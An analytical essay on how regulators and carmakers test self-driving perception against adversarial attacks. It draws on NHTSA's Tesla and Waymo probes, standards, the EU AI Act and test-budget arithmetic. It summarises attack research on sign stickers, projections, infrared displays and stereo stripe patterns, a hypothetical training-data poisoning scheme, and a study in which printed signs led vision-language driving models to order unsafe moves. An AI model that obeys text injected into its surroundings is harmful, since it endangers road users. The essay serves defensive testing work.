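A maker can raise the detection rate by lowering the confidence threshold at which the failsafe triggers, but this also produces more false alarms. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for its thresholds, and when and why it had changed them. It also asked whether updates meant to reduce false braking had caused the software to miss more real hazards. Investigators also asked how Tesla defines "regressions", a term it often uses in its internal documents, and how much it expected each change to reduce crashes and what reduction it measured.

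With a few changes, the same letter could cover a fix for adversarial stickers. NHTSA could ask for the four counts on attacked and clean signs under both software versions, and for the result of an adaptive attack. The letter as sent asked only about natural conditions, so a reply would not show how FSD responds to a lamp or projector tuned to fool it.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case since then.

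### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's driverless cars passed stopped school buses often enough for outsiders to count. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), media reports prompted the investigation. The main dates were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release with the fault |
| 22 September 2025 | First incident that Waymo attributes to the fault |
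| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes a stopped bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query |

Waymo filed the recall more than three weeks after finishing the update. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had emailed the company to ask whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it. NHTSA followed up with 12 requests in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December. It asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after it, the software version in each car, all relevant tests and their results, and any changes planned for the next 120 days. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, because the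 number of violations means little without the number of encounters. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives the deadline as 20 January 2026.

Violations continued after the update. The Austin school district had counted 19 by 20 November. According to KSL's *Probe reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times*, the district said five of them happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may have had the old version. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported a 20th citation by 1 December, and Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reported a count of 23 by late January.

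These figures suggest that the update helped but did not solve the problem. In Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, the Austin district put the earlier average at 1.5 violations a week. The period from 20 November to 23 January included about six school weeks, allowing three for holidays, so the old rate would have produced about nine violations. The district recorded four. If violations occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of four or fewer when nine are expected is about 5%. This is fairly good evidence of an improvement, though a change in Waymo's routes could also explain the drop.

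A count of violations does not show why they happened. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and makes recommendations. On 12 January, a Waymo without passengers stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The November update had changed how much weight the software gave to clearing the road, so the update could have worked as designed and still not prevented this violation.

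Some violations may have had other causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but the Austin and Atlanta districts together counted 25 incidents by late November. Atlanta's count began in May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Any incident before that release must have had a different cause, which an update aimed at the new fault might not fix.

The recall query covers 2,895 cars. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports" (quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations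 since March 2026. NHTSA had reached no conclusion when these articles appeared, only days into the investigation.

NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it counted came after the update is hard to interpret without knowing the periods compared. Eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the update. If NHTSA counted for eight weeks afterwards and found half the incidents on each side, the update made no difference. If it counted until November 2026, about 50 weeks, the same split would mean the weekly rate fell by 84%, or somewhat less after allowing for school holidays. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the agency's filing, notes that the total is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot yet calculate the change in rate.

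### Why counting events does not work for attacks

The expected number of failures on the road, *E*, depends on three quantities:

$$E = M \cdot q \cdot s$$

*M* is the distance driven, *q* is how often per mile the car meets the situation that can make it fail, and *s* is the chance that it then fails. A fix is meant to reduce *s*. Investigators can detect a change in *s* by counting failures only if the situation is common and they know roughly how often it arises.

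School buses satisfy both conditions. Waymo says its cars encounter thousands of them a week, and Austin's buses carry cameras that record cars that pass illegally. After a single video, NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had happened before, because Waymo's cars drive about 2 million miles a week.

If nobody has yet used an adversarial attack in traffic, the number of failures it causes there is zero before and after a software update, whether or not the update works. A few real attacks would add little evidence. Suppose a fleet encounters an average of one sign with an adversarial sticker a year. If the sticker still fools the car 90% of the time, the chance of a year without a failure is about 41%. If the update has cut that rate to 5%, the chance is about 95%. A year without a failure is therefore more likely with a good fix, but it would also be common without one.

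An attacker can also change *q* suddenly. Exposure to glare and school buses depends on the weather and the school timetable, so past exposure is a reasonable guide to the future. But once someone publishes an attack pattern that works, anyone can print it and put it where it does the most harm. NHTSA would get its event data only after people had been in danger.

A vehicle test avoids this problem because the tester puts up the sticker and so decides how often the car meets it. A few dozen approaches can then reveal more about *s* than years of ordinary traffic. NHTSA's test centre could run the reported attack on the old and new software, much as it compared Autopilot's warnings. Information requests don't depend on *q* either, because NHTSA can ask the maker for the results of its private tests. However, NHTSA normally uses these tools after it has reason to suspect a defect, and that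 reason usually comes from events on the road.

Even when NHTSA obtains the evidence, the public may not see it, because makers can request confidential treatment for business information and submit a redacted version for publication. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson raised a similar concern in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in federal crash records limit what outsiders can learn. NHTSA could still publish the success rates before and after a fix without releasing the attack pattern or the training data.

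### Guidance, crash reports, state permits and bills

NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is more explicit about perception attacks than the UN's list of threats. *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) advises makers to consider the manipulation of sensor signals, such as altered road signs, blinded cameras and lidar spoofing. The advice is not binding and sets no test or success rate. In a dispute, it might mainly help to stop a maker from arguing that the risk was unforeseeable.

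Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required makers and operators to report certain crashes in which driver assistance or automated driving was in use. Such reports prompted the visibility investigation, but they can be slow and incomplete. Tesla reported a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024. It also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

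Such reports would reveal few attacks. A car that runs a stop sign altered with a sticker without hitting anything may produce no report, just as Waymo's cars passed school buses without a collision. If there is a crash, someone has to notice the sticker and connect it with the error before rain or a road crew removes it, and an attack that uses a projector may leave no trace.

States can control where driverless cars operate. California requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles for testing and deployment, and applicants for deployment must certify that their vehicles meet current industry standards for defence against cyber attacks. This is again the maker's own declaration, and it does not apply to Level 2 cars, which have a supervising driver. But the department can restrict a permit without waiting for a federal recall. According to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë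 dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after its cars entered stretches closed for roadworks. A similar restriction could keep driverless cars away from a dangerous situation until the maker shows that a perception fix works.

Congress has considered requiring more from manufacturers before deployment. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have required makers of automated vehicles to have a written cybersecurity plan, but it never became law. A 2026 bill of the same name would require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an automated driving system is safe enough. If NHTSA required the safety case to include attack tests, manufacturers could have to run them before release. The requirement would not cover supervised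 systems such as Autopilot, which featured in most of the public demonstrations.

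## How much adversarial testing is required before release

Neither the UN regulations nor US federal standards specify how many attacks a perception system must withstand before it goes on sale. Engineering standards and official recommendations provide some of the missing detail, but a company can usually deviate from them without breaking the law.

### What the standards ask for

Five standards deal with parts of the problem:

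| Standard | Subject | Deliberate attacks on perception |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cyber security engineering for vehicles | The maker rates each threat by harm and ease of attack, then decides how to treat it |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough | Its scope leaves out cyber security threats |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components in vehicles | Its scope covers unsafe errors in their output, without naming attackers |
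| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design and validation of Level 3 and 4 vehicles | It includes cyber security where this affects safety |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | Safety cases for autonomous products | The safety case has to address security, but the maker chooses the tests |

These standards bind a maker only if a contract or regulator requires them. None appears to set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of test runs, though whether any annex suggests a figure is unverified.

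A sticker on a stop sign may go untested under both ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 21448. ISO/SAE 21434 concerns the car's electrical and electronic systems, so a security team can raise the same objection as under UN Regulation 155 and pass the sticker to the safety team. ISO 21448 covers the limits of perception but excludes cyber threats, so the safety team can pass it back. A maker can avoid this gap by giving one team both jobs. The car has to cope with a sign half covered by either snow or a sticker, and both tests need much the same track, cameras and staff.

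Ratings under ISO/SAE 21434 also go out of date. A carmaker can rate how easy an attack is by the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the car it requires. An attack that might take a specialist several months to develop may need only a printer once researchers publish the pattern. A carmaker that tests only highly rated threats could leave this attack untested if it keeps the old rating.

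### The European recommendations of 2021

*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, advises makers to test the security and robustness of AI models throughout their life, including at every update. They wrote it for ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The report also recommends risk assessments specific to AI, records that let investigators reconstruct a decision, and extra checks on the data models use.

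Their advice on attack testing is weaker. They say that red-teaming, in which a group attacks a system as an outsider would, and penetration testing "should also be considered". They suggest checking the same situation before and after an update, but they do so to find faster ways of reaching a decision, not to see whether the update removed a weakness.

Dede and colleagues trained an open detector on German traffic signs, then attacked it by digitally changing a few pixels on a "keep right" sign to imitate a sticker. The detector still found the sign but read it as "priority road". They present one scene and no success rate, so the trial shows that such an attack can work but not how often.

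One hypothetical attack exploits the update process. The attacker puts up signs that look like stop signs but read "SHOP". Cars stop and report an anomaly, and a human reviewer teaches the model to ignore such signs. Once the update reaches the fleet, the attacker can make cars drive past a real stop sign by changing one letter. A fix trained on reports from the road could introduce a weakness this way, and repeating the attack that prompted the fix would not reveal it. The maker would also have to check where the new training data came from and test altered versions of real signs.

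These recommendations were never binding and, according to their legal notice, do not represent Commission policy. Since then, UN Regulation 155 has become compulsory for new cars in the EU, and the EU has adopted its AI Act. Neither appears to require carmakers to use a red team.

### Does the EU AI Act apply to cars?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make a model err, such as adversarial stickers. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks, and it does not apply directly to cars.

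Article 15 does not apply to high-risk AI in vehicles because Annex I of the Act, which sorts product laws into two groups, puts vehicle type approval in Section B. Under Article 2(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few other articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. The exemption is older than the amendment, which added an article on real-world testing to those that apply.

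Article 15 can still affect cars indirectly. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* and the European Commission's *Article 109* reproduce two clauses that require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components under the EU's type-approval and vehicle safety laws. A carmaker would have to meet a robustness requirement only after the Commission had written one into vehicle law, and "taking into account" lets the Commission choose a weak requirement.

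Under the 2026 amendment, sector laws are expected to incorporate the high-risk requirements "in due course", but the amendment sets no date for cars. It moved machinery into Section B as well, but requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), a summary by a European transport-technology partnership, gives the same date for the start of high-risk obligations. Article 15 will still not cover cars from that date, because the exemption in Article 2(2) continues.

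Even then, the new vehicle rules would concern only safety components. The amendment excludes AI used solely for convenience or for assistance unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Lane centring could therefore count as a safety component even if its maker calls it a comfort feature, because a steering error can kill. A display that only shows the speed limit is harder to classify.

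The new Article 60a lets EU countries allow real-world tests of whether AI in Section B products meets the high-risk requirements, including robustness. A country that allows these tests must require a test plan agreed with the authority, but the article does not oblige makers to test. Such tests would be of limited use for adversarial stickers, since nobody should put an altered stop sign on a public road. Makers could use road tests to measure how often a new defence causes unnecessary braking in ordinary traffic, and run the attacks on a closed track.

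### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about their own attack tests. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, released the outline of its safety case in 2021, and in 2023 Waymo described how it builds one. Such documents show which claims a company intends to support before it removes the driver. Neither document appears to include an attack success rate for perception, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence behind any claim that a system resists attacks.

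Some companies invite outsiders to attack their products. Tesla has offered cars or components as targets at the hacking contest Pwn2Own since 2019, but contestants win by breaking into the electronics. Tesla's bug bounty programme excludes attacks that alter a car's surroundings, so the outside testing that Tesla publicly rewards concentrates on conventional security flaws.

It is unverified whether Tesla, Waymo or Mobileye has a red team working on perception, or whether such a team has ever delayed a release. The companies may well run adversarial tests without publishing the results. A regulator could find out by sending an information request like those NHTSA sent to Tesla. The regulator should ask which attacks the team tried, how long it searched for new ones, and what the company changed as a result.

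### A test budget

Without an official number, a maker can start from the confidence it wants. Suppose it tests five attack families: printed patterns, projections, pulsed light, false lidar returns, and sound that disturbs the camera's stabilisation. It tries each in four light or weather conditions and at three speeds, which gives 60 combinations. As the arithmetic for clean retests showed, 59 runs without a successful attack support a success rate under 5%, and 299 support one under 1%. The total per software version is

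$$5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 59 = 3{,}540 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 299 = 17{,}940$$

The rooftop tests took about three minutes a run. At that pace, the smaller budget takes 177 hours, or about 22 eight-hour days, and the larger takes 897 hours, or about 112 days. Neither total includes control runs with clean signs or the work of designing an adaptive attack for each attack family. A family that can both hide and add objects needs two sets of runs.

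The smaller budget also has a statistical problem. If the version passes only when no attack succeeds in any of the 3,540 runs, even a very good one will probably fail. With a true success rate of 0.1% in every combination, its chance of passing is

$$0.999^{3540} \approx 0.03$$

A better plan allows one successful attack per combination and raises the runs in each from 59 to 93, for a total of 5,580. The limit in every combination is still 5%, but the same version now passes about 78% of the time. The extra 2,040 runs mainly make the maker less likely to reject a good fix.

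Ranking risks, simulating some runs and reusing old results can each reduce track time. The table compares examples of each with the two full budgets, assuming that no attack succeeds.

| Plan | Track runs | Hours | Success rate still plausible in the least-tested combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 combinations, 299 runs each | 17,940 | 897 | just under 1% |
| All 60 combinations, 59 runs each | 3,540 | 177 | just under 5% |
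| Risk ranking: 59 runs in 12 combinations, 10 in the other 48 | 1,188 | 59 | 26% |
| Reuse: 59 runs in 24 combinations, 3 in the other 36 | 1,524 | 76 | 63%, unless old results still apply |
| Simulation of all 60, with 59 track runs in 6 | 354 | 18 | depends on the simulator |

Risk ranking cuts the number of runs by two thirds, but an attack could still work about a quarter of the time in any of the 48 lightly tested combinations. The maker should therefore rank combinations by how much harm they could cause and how easily someone could bring them about. Concentrating on common conditions makes sense for natural hazards, but an attacker can wait for a rainy night.

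Reusing earlier test results works best when an update changes only part of the system. In the example, the update affects two of the five attack families, and the other three get only spot checks. Three runs would reveal an attack that now always works, but they would miss a rise in success rate from zero to 20% about half the time. The maker also has to show that the retrained network does not feed the functions left untested. Small losses in robustness can add up over several releases, so a maker that reuses results should still repeat the full set of tests at intervals.

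Simulation saves the most track time but is the hardest method to check. The maker could simulate all 17,940 approaches and use the track only to check the simulator's results. If the attack works up to five times as often on the track as in the simulator, a simulated limit of 1% supports a limit of only 5% on the road. The maker has to establish this ratio on the old software, as in any simulated retest. The ratio may also differ between combinations of conditions, so checking six on the track provides little evidence about pulsed light in fog if none of the six included it.

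### Attacks missing from the list

All these budgets depend on someone having listed the right attack families. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have introduced a family that a list written for sign detectors would probably omit. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked DriveLM, a driving system that queries such a model about the scene and what the car should do. Without access to the model's parameters, they used a readable sign instructing the car to do something unsafe.

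With the attacker's sign added, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer on 81.8% of the driving images used to design the attack and 81.9% of new ones. Without a sign, it gave that answer on only 2.1% of the new images. InternVL, an open model, did so on 51.3% of new images with a sign and 33.1% without one. The sign therefore added about 18 percentage points for InternVL, compared with 80 for GPT-4o.

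Burbano and colleagues then printed their signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car facing an obstacle. GPT-4o output an instruction to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the obstacle, 92.5% with the sign to one side, and 4.3% without a sign. One output mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but still gave the instruction to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

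The experiment included no production car, and both models were general-purpose products without special training for driving. Newer or specially trained models may respond differently. The experiment still exposes a gap in tests that check only whether a car misreads a sign, because the model read the sign correctly and obeyed it. A filter that looks for strange patterns might find nothing unusual in the sign.

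A car has to obey a real "road closed" board, so ignoring all text would be a poor fix. The regression tests would need genuine temporary signs, including handwritten ones. The attack tests would need many different signs, since the same word failed as an attack in one colour scheme and worked in another. Attacks in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so a filter for English commands would leave much of the problem unsolved.

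Another recent attack changes the distance the car measures, without making it misidentify anything. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and finds the same point in both images. The distance *Z* follows from the point's shift *d* between the images, the focal length *f* and the spacing *B* of the lenses:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 0.3 metres apart, a shift of 10 pixels means the object is 30 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every five pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and calculate a shift of 15 pixels, which gives a distance of 20 metres, or 5 pixels, which gives 60 metres.

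The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeated patterns caused depth errors across several sensors, algorithms and AI models, and that a small pattern can be enough. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, the perception system judged part of it to be close enough to trigger a response such as braking. The announcement shows that the weakness is widespread, but it gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often the weakness would affect a car.

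The researchers also developed defences that target the cause. For conventional algorithms, a software change detects repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing a wrong match. They modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, and tested the approach in simulation and on a real vehicle. This kind of fix is easier to test broadly because the tester can vary the width and spacing of the stripes instead of collecting examples of known attacks.

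Human testers could watch a third type of attack without noticing it. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, fitted a spinning display with infrared lights to traffic signs. The pattern is invisible to people but shows up on a camera without an infrared filter. The team tested 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. The attack suits dawn and night, when cameras use longer exposures, and an attacker can switch it on for one car. Testers therefore need recordings from the car's own camera, and tests in daylight alone would probably miss the problem.

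A longer list will eventually become outdated too. A maker can keep it useful for longer by asking, for each sensor, what an outsider could change in its input and which of those changes could make the car brake, steer or fail to stop. It should also set aside time for a red team that does not have to follow the list. In the example budget, one more attack family adds 12 combinations, or 708 runs at 59 per combination. The maker could reserve that many runs for whatever the red team finds.

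### How much is enough?

The case for modest testing is that attacks are rare and other hazards kill more people. In 2021, Dede and colleagues reported that the known threats to AI in vehicles came from theoretical analyses and experiments in controlled environments. NHTSA's investigations of Tesla and Waymo concerned inattentive drivers, poor visibility and school buses. Testing for attacks such as projected stop signs also takes engineers' time away from hazards such as fog.

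Suppose a fleet encounters severe glare 100,000 times a year, and better software cuts its failure rate in glare from 0.1% to 0.05%. That prevents 50 failures a year. A fix that cuts an adversarial sticker's success rate from 90% to 5% prevents an average of 0.85 failures per encounter, so the fleet would have to encounter such stickers about 59 times a year for this fix to prevent as many failures.

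One attack could cause all 59 encounters. Every car in the fleet runs identical software, so one sticker at a busy junction could affect 59 cars in a day. Human drivers do not all share one weakness. But Dede and colleagues rate the wider spread of an altered sign's effects as low because it affects only passing cars, and they say workers could restore the sign within hours of its discovery. If a car has no driver, however, nobody inside may notice the sticker.

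The two sides also disagree less when an attack test reveals an ordinary hazard. Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, points out that repeated patterns can cause the same errors without an attacker, so testing stripes also protects cars from errors caused by striped fences. The same is true of flashing emergency lights. A sign with commands for a car is less likely to appear by accident, although an advertisement or a protester's placard might resemble one.

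It makes sense to base the amount of testing on what the car can do after an error. For a dashboard display, a maker could reasonably test only the reported attack and a few variations. If a supervised car brakes or steers in response to what it detects, the 1,188-run plan with an adaptive attack would be a sensible minimum. A driverless car should face all 60 combinations and an open-ended search before its first release and after any major retraining. No standard prescribes these levels, and a regulator might choose others.

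The 5,580-run version would take 279 hours, or about 35 days on one track. That is a modest expense for a company whose driverless cars cover millions of miles, but it could be too much for a small maker that updates a display every month. Thirty-five days is also too long to withhold a fix for an attack that people are already using on the road. In that case, the maker should release the update as a partial fix once it passes the regression tests, then finish the runs while customers use it.
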